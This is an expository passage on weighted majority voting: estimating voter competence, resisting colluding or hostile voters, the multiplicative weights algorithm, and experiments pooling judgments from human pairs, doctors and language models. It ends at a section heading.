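Dawid and Skene's method allows a voter to be better at recognising one option than the other. Each round of estimation fits the observed votes at least as well as the one before. But the process can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the result can depend on the initial guesses.

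*Beyond Condorcet* (Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues, 2011) applies the method to voting records, with one competence per voter. An answer with a 0.39 probability of being correct adds 0.39 to the score of every voter who chose it. In the paper's example, five voters answer ten questions. The first column of estimates below comes from scoring the voters against the simple majority, the second from repeating the two steps once, and the last is the published result.

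| True competence | Correct votes out of 10 | Agreement with the majority | After one more round | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 0.54 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 0.92 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 0.92 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

A simple majority gets six of the ten questions right. The voter who got all ten right agrees with it on only those six, so she starts with the second-lowest score. Weights based on these first scores still give only six correct answers. But the estimated probability that the answer is right is now only slightly above one half for several of the wrong answers, which raises her score and lowers the worst voter's. Her score keeps rising and the worst voter's keeps falling in further rounds, and the final weights get all ten questions right.

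Baharad and colleagues also ran simulations with competences spread evenly between 0 and 1, requiring only that a unanimous vote be more likely right than wrong. A simple majority was right about 69% of the time, however many voters there were. With many voters and a record of votes on 100 questions, weighting voters by a single comparison with the majority raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and repeating the procedure added another 4, bringing it to 94%. With a record of only ten questions, the gains were about 12 and 3 points.

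Parisi and colleagues need no first guess because they use the covariance between each pair of voters, which measures how much more often the two vote alike than would be expected from how often each one picks each option. Raw agreement can mislead when one option is usually correct. On an exam where 95% of the statements are true, a student who always ticks "true" agrees with good classmates about 95% of the time, but her covariance with every classmate is zero.

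If the voters err independently, the covariance of voters i and j is

(2π_i − 1) × (2π_j − 1) × (1 − b²)

Here π is a voter's average accuracy over the two options, and b is the difference between how often each option is correct. The covariance between two voters is therefore a constant times the product of their values of 2π − 1. The leading eigenvector of the covariance table gives these values up to a common factor and a common sign. Parisi and colleagues use them as weights, which are similar to the cautious weight, and choose the sign by assuming that most voters are better than chance.

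These weights also separate useless voters from hostile ones. In crowdsourcing, where many strangers label data for pay, a spammer is a worker who answers at random. His covariance with everyone is zero, so his weight is too. A worker who knows the answers and reverses them has large negative covariances with honest workers, so the method counts each of his votes for the opposite answer.

In the simulations, 100 programs with accuracies between 0.3 and 0.8 classified 600 items. The most accurate program had the largest weight at least 80% of the time, and one of the five largest weights more than 99% of the time. On 17 real datasets, alternating estimation did at least as well starting from the spectral weights as from a simple majority. The spectral weights are less suitable when one voter is far better than all the others, because they understate that voter's advantage.

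### Wrong majorities and colluding groups

If most voters are worse than chance, the methods fail in different ways. Take two voters of competence 0.7 and three of competence 0.3. A simple majority is right 41.5% of the time, and correct log-odds weights would raise this to 83.7%. Each of the better voters agrees with the majority of the others only 43.7% of the time, and each of the worse ones exactly half the time. Weights based on agreement therefore reverse the better voters' votes and ignore the rest, so accuracy is 30%. The methods that fit all the votes together find the right sizes for the weights, but if they assume that most voters are better than chance, they give every weight the wrong sign, and accuracy falls to 16.3%.

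In simulations by Baharad and colleagues, most of the procedure's errors came from trials in which it settled on the mirror image of the true competences and answered every question wrongly. These mirrored estimates fit the votes as well as the true competences do, so the group cannot detect the error from the votes alone.

When voters are weighted by how often they agree with the majority of the others, a colluding group can take over the vote even if its members know nothing. Suppose a group consists of three honest voters of competence 0.7 and a bloc of three who all follow one coin toss. For each honest voter, the bloc is a majority of the other five, so she agrees with that majority half the time and gets no weight. Each bloc member agrees with the majority of the other five 81.5% of the time and gets a positive weight. The bloc therefore decides every vote, and accuracy is 50%, compared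 with 57.9% under equal weights and 78.4% if only the honest voters voted.

Parisi and colleagues analyse larger groups that contain such a "cartel", whose members aim at a target of their own. If that target is unrelated to the truth, the spectral method ignores the cartel completely in a long record, provided that the sum of (2π_i − 1)² is larger for the honest voters than for the cartel. For cartel members, π_i measures how accurately they follow their own target. In simulations with a cartel of 20 out of 100, the spectral weights still gave a nearly perfect result, while a simple majority and alternating estimation that started from the majority were both far less accurate. When the cartel became too large, every method failed.

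The condition favours disciplined cartels. A member who always follows the cartel's target adds 1 to the cartel's sum, whereas an honest voter of competence 0.7 adds only 0.16 to the honest voters' sum. With 100 honest voters of that competence, 20 disciplined members who share a coin toss therefore dominate the spectral weights, and accuracy falls to 50%. A simple majority of the same 120 voters is right more than 99% of the time. Alternating estimation that starts from this majority begins close to the truth and should stay there, but a solution in which the cartel is always right and everyone else guesses fits the votes even better.

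A group can look for signs of collusion in the covariance table, where a single cartel adds a second pattern that independent voters cannot produce. In the real datasets where the programs' errors were nearly independent, the first pattern accounted for more than 80% of the variation. In the datasets with many poor programs, the first pattern accounted for about 51% and the second for another 15%.

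### Judges who set the weights

A group can also appoint somebody to assess the voters, as academic conferences do when senior researchers oversee reviewers. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2022), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, model a fallible judge. He estimates each voter's competence as the rate at which she would agree with him, then weights her vote by the log-odds of that estimate. The formula for agreement with a majority applies again, with the judge's competence in place of P. His weights have the right signs and order if his competence is above one half, and every sign is wrong if it is below.

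In their example, five voters have competences 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A simple majority is right with probability 0.82. The best rule follows the strongest voter and is right with probability 0.9. A judge of competence 0.6 gives the strongest voter a weight of only 0.32, but the weighted vote is still right with probability 0.898. The judge would need a competence above 0.962 to reproduce the best rule. A judge of competence 0.4 gives the same weights as the judge of competence 0.6 but with opposite signs, so the group is right with probability only 0.102.

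Several judges can average their weights. The average is exactly right if the judges' errors cancel, meaning that the geometric mean of their estimates of a voter's odds equals her true odds. Judges who estimate competence by agreement cannot meet this condition, because each one shifts the estimate towards one half or past it. One judge with an extreme opinion can also distort the average. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, therefore consider making every judge's weights add up to 1. They also consider forbidding negative weights.

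If the judge comes from the group, the group loses a vote. When all five members have competence 0.7, a simple majority is right 83.7% of the time. If one of them becomes the judge, there are no differences in competence for him to find, and the remaining four are right 78.4% of the time.

Abramowitz and colleagues simulated groups of 5 and 11 whose members were randomly assigned to be judges or voters. When competences were spread evenly over a range, having one judge almost always lowered accuracy, except when nobody's competence was below one half. One judge raised accuracy when competences clustered around a moderately high average, but not when the average was 0.8 or more. One judge also helped when everyone was better than chance and expertise was rare. The benefit of a second judge seldom made up for the loss of that member's vote.

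### What an error in the weights costs

Many sets of weights lead to the same decisions, so many errors in the weights don't change any decisions. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a group with competences 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6. Under the correct weights, the three best members decide by simple majority and the fourth has no influence. The table shows what happens if the group knows the three best members' competences but misjudges the fourth's.

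| Estimated competence of the 0.6 voter | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.636 | 0.845 |
| 0.636 to 0.757 | 0.839 |
| 0.757 to 0.837 | 0.810 |
| 0.837 to 0.966 | 0.759 |
| above 0.966 | 0.600 |

Accuracy falls in steps because it changes only when some combination of voters gains or loses the power to win. Each step is larger than the last because the weak voter overrules increasingly reliable opponents.

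In their numerical examples, Bai and colleagues find that overestimating a voter usually lowers accuracy more than underestimating her. As long as weights do not become negative, underestimating a voter can at worst remove her from the decision. If the group gave its best member no weight, it would still be right 76.5% of the time.

If the estimates are correct on average, so that voters with an estimated competence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time on average, then the accuracy the group calculates from them matches the accuracy it achieves on average. Raw scores from short records do not meet this condition, because the voters with the best scores were usually lucky as well as good.

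Even with such estimates, the group would do better if it knew the true competences. Under Bai and colleagues' bound, this group's average loss is at most about five percentage points if every estimate is within 0.05 of the truth. In their experiments with equally competent voters, group size had little effect on the loss.

Errors in judging the final probability are less serious. People tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. A group that distorts only the final probability in this way still chooses correctly as long as the more likely option seems more likely.

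### When equal weights are better

Equal weights require no data. Estimated weights contain errors, so they improve on equal weights only when the gain from weighting exceeds the loss from those errors. The amount of data this takes depends on how much the voters differ in accuracy.

Suppose a group has three voters of competence 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. A simple majority is right with probability 0.792, while the best rule, which follows the strong voter, is right with probability 0.9. The table gives the group's average accuracy when it uses Bayesian weights with α = β = 1 and has scored each voter on the same number of past questions.

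| Scored answers per voter | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.718 |
| 3 | 0.770 |
| 4 | 0.795 |
| 5 | 0.812 |
| 10 | 0.866 |

Four scored answers per voter are enough to beat equal weights, because the strong voter stands out quickly and is worth following.

With competences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the best rule again follows the strongest voter. It is right with probability 0.8, only 0.012 more than a simple majority, whereas following the second-best voter by mistake lowers the probability to 0.7, which is 0.088 less than a simple majority. By the normal approximation, estimated weights become more accurate than a simple majority at about 40 scored answers per voter.

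If all three voters have competence 0.7, equal weights are optimal, so estimating the weights can only lower accuracy. With five scored answers per voter, Bayesian weights lower it from 0.784 to 0.697, slightly worse than a single member. Most of this loss comes from a prior that treats a competence of 0.1 as no less likely than 0.7, so an honest voter who happens to get only one or two of the five right has her votes reversed. A group that has reason to expect competences around 0.7 can set α = 7 and β = 3, as if each member had already given seven right answers and three wrong ones. A newcomer then starts with a weight of 0.85 instead of zero, and a score of five out of five raises it only to 1.39. The group's accuracy is then about 0.77.

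Abramowitz and Mattei cite a finding that the best weights do little better than equal ones when voters' competences follow a bell curve. In such groups, it often makes sense to keep votes equal unless voters have long track records or one voter's results are far from the rest. The case for estimating weights is much stronger when the group may contain members who are worse than chance, since a simple majority then loses more accuracy and even a rough estimate can show which votes to ignore.

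## Weights that are cut after each mistake

A group that votes on many questions, and learns the correct answer after each one, can weight its voters without estimating their competence. Every voter starts with a weight of 1, the side with more total weight wins, and after each question the group halves the weight of everybody who was wrong. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) designed this method in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* to combine the predictions of computer programs.

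If a group has three voters who are always right and four who are always wrong, a simple majority is wrong on every question, but the algorithm is wrong only once.

| Question | Weight of the three right voters | Weight of the four wrong voters | Group's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | wrong |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 4 | 3 | 0.5 | right |

Even with a million always-wrong voters and only one who is always right, the group errs on the first 20 questions and never again.

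An older rule, the halving algorithm, permanently ignores a voter after her first mistake. If one of n voters is perfect, the group errs at most log2(n) times, because each of its mistakes removes at least half of the remaining voters. With 100 voters, that is at most six mistakes. But if nobody is perfect, the rule eventually removes everybody, whereas halving a voter's weight lets her recover from a mistake.

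### The bound on the group's mistakes

Littlestone and Warmuth prove that the group cannot err much more often than its best voter. Let n be the number of voters, m the number of mistakes the best voter makes, and M the number the group makes. The proof tracks the total weight of all the voters.

1. The total starts at n and never rises.
2. When the group errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side. Halving that side removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, the total is therefore at most n × (3/4)^M.
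3. The best voter's weight is (1/2)^m, and the total cannot be smaller than that.
4. So (1/2)^m is at most n × (3/4)^M. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

M ≤ (m + log2(n)) / log2(4/3) ≈ 2.41 × (m + log2(n))

If the best of 100 voters makes 10 mistakes, the group makes at most 2.41 × (10 + 6.64), or about 40, no matter how many questions it answers.

Bad voters affect the bound only through the log2(n) term. Adding 900 always-wrong voters to the original 100 raises the bound from 40 to 48. Having several good voters lowers it. If k voters make at most m mistakes each, log2(n/k) replaces log2(n). With 20 such voters among the original 100, the bound is about 30.

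The proof uses no probabilities. Blum points out in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* that it assumes nothing about the voters' quality or independence. The bound therefore holds even if voters copy one another, if their competence changes from day to day, or if 99 of the 100 are saboteurs who plan their votes together.

### Random choice and gentler cuts

The algorithm does worst on a question where slightly more than half of the weight is on the wrong side, because the group errs but removes only about a quarter of the total weight. In a randomised version, the group chooses each option with a probability equal to its share of the weight, so it has a nearly even chance of being right on such a question.

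If a share F of the weight is on the wrong side, the group errs with probability F, and halving removes F/2 of the total. The total after all the questions is then at most n × e^(−M/2), where M is now the expected number of mistakes. Comparing this with the best voter's weight gives

M ≤ 1.39 × m + 2 × ln(n)

For 100 voters and a best voter who errs 10 times, the bound is about 23 instead of 40.

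The group can also cut weights by less than half. Smaller cuts take longer to remove bad voters' influence, but over a long series of questions they bring the group's accuracy closer to that of its best voter. The table gives the bounds for 100 voters.

| A wrong voter's weight is multiplied by | Best voter errs 10 times: heavier side wins | Best voter errs 10 times: random choice | Best voter errs 1,000 times: heavier side wins | Best voter errs 1,000 times: random choice |
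|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 23 | 2,425 | 1,396 |
| 0.75 | 56 | 30 | 2,189 | 1,169 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 57 | 2,144 | 1,100 |

No rule without random choice can guarantee fewer than about twice as many mistakes as the best voter makes. Suppose two voters disagree on every question, and the correct answer is always the one the group rejects. After 2m + 1 questions, the group has been wrong every time, but one of the voters has made at most m mistakes. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, show that for any number of voters n and any limit m on the best voter's mistakes, the best randomised rule has a guarantee about half that of the best rule without random choice. Its expected number of mistakes exceeds m by an amount on the order of √(m × ln(n)) + ln(n).

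The randomised version has a better guarantee, but it can make more mistakes on ordinary questions. With three always-right and four always-wrong voters, it errs about 1.5 times on average, while following the heavier side makes one mistake. Yudkowsky (2008), in a blog post also called *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, argued that "worst case" here means an opponent who can foresee everything except the random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that people prepare for such an opponent because they do not know which cases they will meet. Random choice is more attractive when a vote has saboteurs who know the weights, since they are such an opponent. Without saboteurs, following the heavier side will often be more accurate, because choosing randomly in proportion to weight is the same as following one voter drawn at random, with heavier voters more likely to be drawn.

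### Mirror voters

The basic algorithm reduces the influence of worse-than-random voters almost to nothing, but it never reverses their votes. To make use of those votes, the group can add a *mirror voter* for each member, an imaginary voter who always votes the opposite way. This doubles the number of voters, which adds 1 to the logarithm in the bound and raises the bound by about 2.4 mistakes.

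Suppose 100 voters answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The best voter gets 30 wrong, and a saboteur gets 95 wrong. The weighted vote then makes at most 88 mistakes. Adding a mirror of each voter, who always gives the opposite answer, lowers that limit to 30, because the saboteur's mirror gets only five wrong.

A member who has been wrong e times and right c times has a weight of (1/2)^e, and her mirror has (1/2)^c. Together they add the difference, (1/2)^e − (1/2)^c, to the option she votes for. The difference is positive if she has been right more often than wrong. If she has been wrong more often, it is negative, and her vote counts against that option. If she votes by coin flip, both weights soon become tiny.

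### What the bound leaves out

The algorithm is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best voter, but not as well as the group could do by pooling its votes. After 100 questions, a voter of competence 0.9 has made about 10 mistakes and a voter of competence 0.6 about 40, so the first has about a billion times the weight of the second. Under log-odds weights, the first would have only 5.4 times as much. Even among equally good voters, one will by luck make a few fewer mistakes than the others and then outweigh all of them together.

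The table compares the accuracy of three rules. The log-odds weights are calculated from each voter's true competence. The last column shows the accuracy that halving the weights approaches after many questions.

| Group | Simple majority | Log-odds weights | Halved weights in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters at 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.700 |
| Two at 0.9 and three at 0.6 | 0.877 | 0.927 | 0.900 |
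| Three at 0.7 and a bloc of ten that is right 56.5% of the time | 0.565 | 0.565 | 0.700 |
| Three always right and four always wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Log-odds weights do best in the second group, where the voters are independent and their competence is fixed, while halving does best in the third, where the bloc breaks the assumption of independence. Berend and Kontorovich say the two approaches have such different weights and guarantees because they rest on different assumptions.

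A group can get some of the benefits of both by treating a voting rule as an extra voter. If three voters of competence 0.7 add a fourth who always sides with their simple majority, the fourth is right 78.4% of the time, and the algorithm comes to follow her. The group could add another who votes as the log-odds weights recommend. Each addition only slightly increases the logarithm in the mistake bound. Blum also mentions modified algorithms that compete with the best weighted combination of voters when predictions are numbers and the penalty is the squared error.

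The bound is weak when even the best voter is mediocre. A reader in a later discussion of Yudkowsky's post gives the example of a voter who is right on 59 of 100 questions, paired with one who always gives the opposite answer. The bound is then 2.41 × (41 + 1), or about 101 mistakes in 100 questions. Over a long series, the bound for halved weights is better than a coin toss only if the best voter is right more than about 79% of the time. The group may still make far fewer mistakes than the bound allows.

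The algorithm also needs the correct answers, so it can't be used for most juries and elections. If a group can check only some questions, the bound covers only those. A hostile voter who can tell which questions the group will check can vote honestly on them and wrongly on the rest, and keep her full weight.

### Hostile voters who watch their weight

Two studies examine a group with one honest voter, who is right with a fixed probability, and one hostile voter, who knows every correct answer and how the weights work. The group's prediction is the weighted average of their votes, coded as 0 and 1. The distance between this average and the correct answer equals the chance of error in the randomised version, which chooses 1 with probability equal to the average.

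*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) finds that if the hostile voter must fix all her votes in advance, always voting wrongly is close to her best plan. She soon loses her weight, and the group's long-run error rate equals the honest voter's.

She can do more damage by adapting her votes to the current weights. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) describes a simple plan. She votes wrongly when her weight equals the honest voter's. If he is right, her share of the total weight falls from one half to one third. She then votes correctly until he makes a mistake, which makes their weights equal again, and she goes back to voting wrongly. If he is right 70% of the time, this raises the group's long-run error rate from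 30% to 33.5%. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no plan can raise it above 51% in this case.

One defence is to make the cuts gentler over time. Under one such formula, a mistake on the 100th question multiplies a voter's weight by 0.79, and a mistake on the 10,000th multiplies it by 0.98. The hostile voter then cannot raise the long-run error rate above the honest voter's.

### Forgetting old records

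A voter who turns hostile after a long good record can do a lot of damage before her weight falls far enough for the others to outvote her. Suppose four voters start with equal weights, and one is right on the first 100 questions while the others are wrong 30 times each. She then votes wrongly every time, and the others vote correctly from then on. If the group halves the weight of each voter who was wrong after every question, she misleads it 29 times before the other three together outweigh her. Outweighing her would take longer if the others kept making mistakes.

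The damage depends heavily on how the group updates its weights.

| How the group updates the weights | Mistakes before the other three outvote her |
|---|---|
| Halve after every question | 29 |
| The same, but never cut a weight that is 2.5% of the total or less | at most 5 |
| Halve after every question, then share out 5% of the total weight equally | at most 4 |
| Halve only after questions that the group gets wrong | at most 2 |

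The last method is Littlestone and Warmuth's original one, and the bound of 2.41 × (m + log2(n)) holds for it too. It works well here because once the good voter outweighs the others combined, the group makes no more mistakes until she starts voting wrongly. The others therefore keep a combined weight at least half as large as hers.

Under this method, a voter who has often been wrong when the group was wrong keeps a low weight even if she later becomes its best member. After 30 such mistakes, her weight is about a billionth. Littlestone and Warmuth address this with the minimum weight in the second row. It limits the group's mistakes in each stretch of questions relative to the best voter in that stretch, and the group does not need to know when one stretch ends and the next begins. The minimum also weakens the bound. If it is 10% of the average weight, the bound for 100 voters and a best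 voter who errs 10 times rises from 40 to 65 mistakes.

Mark Herbster and Warmuth introduced the method of sharing out part of the weight, which is called Fixed Share. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) explains that it aims to predict almost as well as someone who, in hindsight, divided the questions into stretches and followed the best voter in each. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) explains that the method assumes a fixed chance, at each question, that the old records stop mattering and the group must choose a new voter to follow. If that chance is zero, the group always keeps using the old records, and if it is one, the group ignores them altogether.

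Forgetting past mistakes too fast gives bad voters their influence back. Suppose one voter is always right and 99 are always wrong. If the group redistributes 5% of the total weight equally among all voters after each question, the wrong voters' share settles at about 10%, and the group is right. If it redistributes 30%, their share settles at about 59%, and the group is wrong every time.

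## Experiments on groups of unequal ability

Researchers have tested the theory on pairs of people, doctors and language models. Weak partners lower accuracy, as the theory predicts, and weighting helps. But real voters share many more errors than independent voters would, so the gains from adding voters and weighting their votes are much smaller than the formulas for independent votes suggest.

### Pairs judging faint images

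Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, asked when two people working together see more accurately than the better of them does alone. Both partners watched two brief displays of six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each partner first decided alone which display it was in. If they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer.

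Majority voting cannot make a group of two more accurate than its better member, because settling disagreements by coin toss gives the group only the average of the two members' competences. To do better, the two have to share more than their votes, such as how sure they are.

Bahrami and colleagues measured each person's *sensitivity*, which is how steeply her accuracy rises as the target becomes clearer. In the model that fitted their data best, a person's confidence is the strength of her impression divided by the noise in her own vision, and the pair follows whoever is more confident. If the partners' sensitivities are s_1 and s_2, the pair's sensitivity is then

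(s_1 + s_2) / √2

If two partners with sensitivities s_1 and s_2 report only the ratio of their impression to their noise, the pair's sensitivity is (s_1 + s_2)/√2. This exceeds the better partner's sensitivity only if the weaker partner's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better partner's. If the partners could report their impressions and their noise separately, the pair's sensitivity would be √(s_1² + s_2²), which is never below the better partner's.

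The table applies these formulas to a target that the better partner identifies 84% of the time.

| Weaker partner's sensitivity, as a share of the better one's | Weaker partner's competence | Coin toss when they disagree | Follow the more confident | Share impressions and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
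| 41% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Confidence misleads the pair in the lower rows because a partner who sees only noise will still sometimes feel sure, and the other partner cannot tell those occasions from real sightings.

In the first experiment, 15 pairs with members of similar ability did better than their better members. In the second, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added noise to the images seen by one partner, both or neither. Pairs beat their better member when both or neither had the noise. When only one partner had it, pairs showed no reliable gain, and in most cases where the weaker partner had less than 40% of the other's sensitivity, the pair did worse than the better partner alone. The gain rose with the ratio of the weaker partner's sensitivity to the stronger's, almost exactly as the formula predicts.

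Two more experiments tested whether pairs needed to talk, and whether they needed feedback, to beat their better member. Fourteen pairs could exchange only their choices but learned the correct answer each time. They did no better than their better member, as the theory predicts when two people share only their votes. Eleven pairs talked but never learned the answers, and they still beat their better member.

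*Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion* later found the same kind of gain in a different task. Pairs who looked for changes in pictures of natural scenes were more sensitive than the better member of each pair.

There is less evidence for a loss between unequal partners, but a follow-up experiment also supports it. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes this experiment, in which one partner saw noisier images than the other. Fifteen pairs who talked did worse than their better member (p = 0.03), while 15 pairs who did not talk did at least as well as theirs. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.014). Conversation therefore seems to give a weak partner's opinion too much weight.

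### Partners who trust each other too equally

Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) measured how much weight people give a partner's judgment. According to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China worked in pairs on 256 rounds of a similar visual task. Each man gave his answer and his confidence in it. When the two disagreed, the researchers picked one of them at random to decide for both.

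On average, the better partner was right about 70% of the time and the weaker one about 30%. These figures add up to 100%, so they appear to cover only the rounds in which exactly one partner was right. The better partners adopted the other man's answer more than 40% of the time, and the weaker partners adopted the better man's answer only about half the time.

The researchers' benchmark is that the better partner should give way in 30% of disagreements. This is right only if he can tell from the other man's confidence when to do so. If confidence were no guide, he should never give way, because his own answer is right in 70% of disagreements. Giving way at random in 30% of them would lower his accuracy to 58%, and doing so in 40% would lower it to 54%. A weaker partner who adopts the other's answer at random in half of disagreements is right in 50% of them. Whether the better partner should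 give way 30% of the time or never, the men weighted their votes too equally.

This *equality bias* persisted when the researchers showed both men how well each was doing, when they secretly made the task harder for the weaker one, and when they paid for correct answers. The first result matters most for weighted voting, because people may fail to use good estimates of competence even when they have them. Bahador Bahrami, the study's senior author, suggests that people may want to share responsibility for mistakes and the better partner may not want to exclude the weaker one.

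Medical Xpress calls the bias apparently universal because the three countries did not differ significantly. That goes too far, since the study tested only 49 pairs of men, or about 16 per country if the split was even, and could easily have missed a moderate difference between countries.

Attempts to change the bias have had mixed results. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* describes an earlier experiment in which testosterone made the better partners rely more on themselves, as they should. But it did the same to the weaker partners, and the pairs' joint accuracy fell. The oxytocin study itself did not find the drop in joint accuracy that the researchers expected. An exploratory analysis suggested that both partners moved towards the correct weights between 49 and 60 minutes after the dose, but this needs a separate test.

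### Pooled medical diagnoses

Doctors who judge the same case separately are closer to the theory's independent voters than partners who talk. Ralf Kurvers and colleagues (2016) used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, they combined the diagnoses by simple majority and by following the most confident doctor. Both rules beat the best doctor in the group when the doctors were similarly accurate, but did worse than the best doctor when accuracy differed too much. This was true for groups of different sizes and for best doctors of different skill.

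The result fits the log-odds rule for adding a pair of voters. A doctor of competence 0.8 is right more often when voting with two colleagues of competence 0.7 than when deciding alone, but with two of competence 0.6 the majority is right only 74.4% of the time.

*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested three rules for deciding whether a woman should return for further tests after a mammogram. The first was a simple majority. The quorum rule recalls her if a set number of radiologists want to, and the weighted quorum rule also gives some radiologists more weight. All three rules found more cancers than single radiologists did and raised fewer false alarms. The two studies do not conflict if the radiologists in the earlier one were close in skill.

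Comparing a group with its average member makes pooling look better than comparing it with its best member. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* combined the ranked lists of possible diagnoses that doctors and medical students gave for the same case, weighting each person equally. The pooled list counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among its top three. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time on average, groups of two about 75%, groups of five about 80% and groups of nine 85.6%. The study does not show whether groups beat their best members.

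Leaving out the medical students raised the accuracy of groups of nine only to 86.2%, and leaving out the senior doctors instead lowered it only to 82.1%. Neither change was statistically significant. These results fit the theory for questions with many possible answers, where wrong answers tend to scatter and even fairly weak voters add useful evidence. They also suggest that rank is a poor basis for weighting votes.

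*Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* found the same for experience. General practitioners with more years in practice were not reliably more accurate, whether they diagnosed written cases or patients played by actors. Confidence was related to accuracy for the written cases but not for the actors. Weighting opinions by confidence would therefore have helped with the written cases but added noise with the actors, so a clinic that wants to weight its doctors' opinions needs records of how accurate their past diagnoses were.

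### Questions a weaker model can rescue or spoil

Language models can answer thousands of questions many times, so researchers can directly measure what a weak voter adds. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, collected 767,520 answers to multiple-choice science questions from ten mid-sized, publicly downloadable models. Each model answered every question 24 times. Ali then paired the models, giving the stronger one a weight of 1 and the weaker one a chosen weight, and compared each pair with its stronger member alone.

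The method starts from a simple identity. Every question falls into one of four groups:

- Both models are right.
- Only the stronger model is right, so the weaker one could spoil the answer.
- Only the weaker model is right, so it could rescue the answer.
- Both are wrong.

The stronger model's accuracy is the share of questions that both get right plus the share that the weaker one could spoil. The weaker model's accuracy is the share that both get right plus the share that it could rescue. Subtracting one from the other gives

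share that could be spoiled − share that could be rescued = accuracy gap

Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the stronger model gets 70 right, the weaker one gets 60 right, and both are right on 50. Adding the weaker model's vote can then fix up to 10 of the stronger model's errors and spoil up to 20 of its correct answers. The difference equals the accuracy gap of 10, whether or not the models' errors are independent. The actual gain or loss depends on how often the vote is right on these 30 questions. Voting can also change the answer when both models are right or both are wrong, but Ali found that this had almost no effect on average.

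A model with less weight can overrule a stronger one because each model can split its 24 answers between the options. If the stronger model chooses X 13 times and Y 11 times, a weaker model that always chooses Y can tip the result to Y. The split plays the same role as the confidence that human partners report to each other.

Ali's main test gave the weaker of two models 40% of the total weight. On 3,000 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test with 4 to 10 options per question, the vote rescued about 34% of the questions the weaker model could rescue and spoiled about 17% of those it could spoil. At these average rates, adding the weaker model helps only if the number of questions it can rescue is at least about as large as the accuracy gap between the models. The pair in the example, with 10 rescuable questions and a gap of 10, would roughly break even.

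Of the 45 possible pairs of models, 20 were more accurate than their stronger member. The largest gain, 2.7 percentage points, came from two models that were right 47.4% and 46.7% of the time and often erred on different questions. The two most accurate models, at 69.0% and 67.9%, gained 1.5 points when the weaker one had 40% of the weight and 1.9 points when the weights were equal. This fits the theory, in which voters of nearly equal accuracy should have nearly equal weights.

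A pair can beat its stronger member and still be a poor choice. The pair at 47.4% and 46.7% reached about 50%, far below the best single model's 69%. When the voters can be chosen, it is better to start with the best one.

On two harder tests for weaker voters, pooling usually did harm. With the same 40% share on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult science questions, only 11 of the 45 pairs gained, and 11 others gained nothing at any weight that Ali tried. The third test had 98 questions on digital forensics, in which the models used software tools to examine disk images and network traffic. There, 7 pairs gained, 35 gained nothing at any weight, and the average pair lost 3.5 points.

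The best two models on the forensic test answered 31.1% and 22.4% of the questions correctly. Only the weaker of the two was right on 2.6% of the questions, and only the stronger was right on about 11.3%, so the weaker model needed a very small weight to help.

| Weight of the weaker model (stronger model = 1) | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.1% |
| 1/12 to 1/6 | 32.7% |
| 2/3 | 30.6% |
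| 1 | 30.6% |
| 4 | 22.4% |

With a weight between 1/12 and 1/6, the weaker model broke ties among the stronger one's answers and otherwise changed little. In theory, weak voters play the same role when a strong one outweighs them. The 1.5-point gain came from only two questions, so it could be luck. The gain also depends on a grading method that counts all correct wordings as one answer but leaves wrong answers divided. A group without an answer key could not count votes this way.

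Ali tested whether chosen weights carry over to new questions by picking them on 40% of the SuperGPQA questions and applying them to the other 60%, over 500 random splits. Compared with the stronger model alone, equal weights lowered accuracy by an average of 0.77 points, and the chosen weights raised it by an average of 0.51 points. The result supports weighting, but the gain was small even though each model had about 1,200 scored questions.

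### How many errors models share

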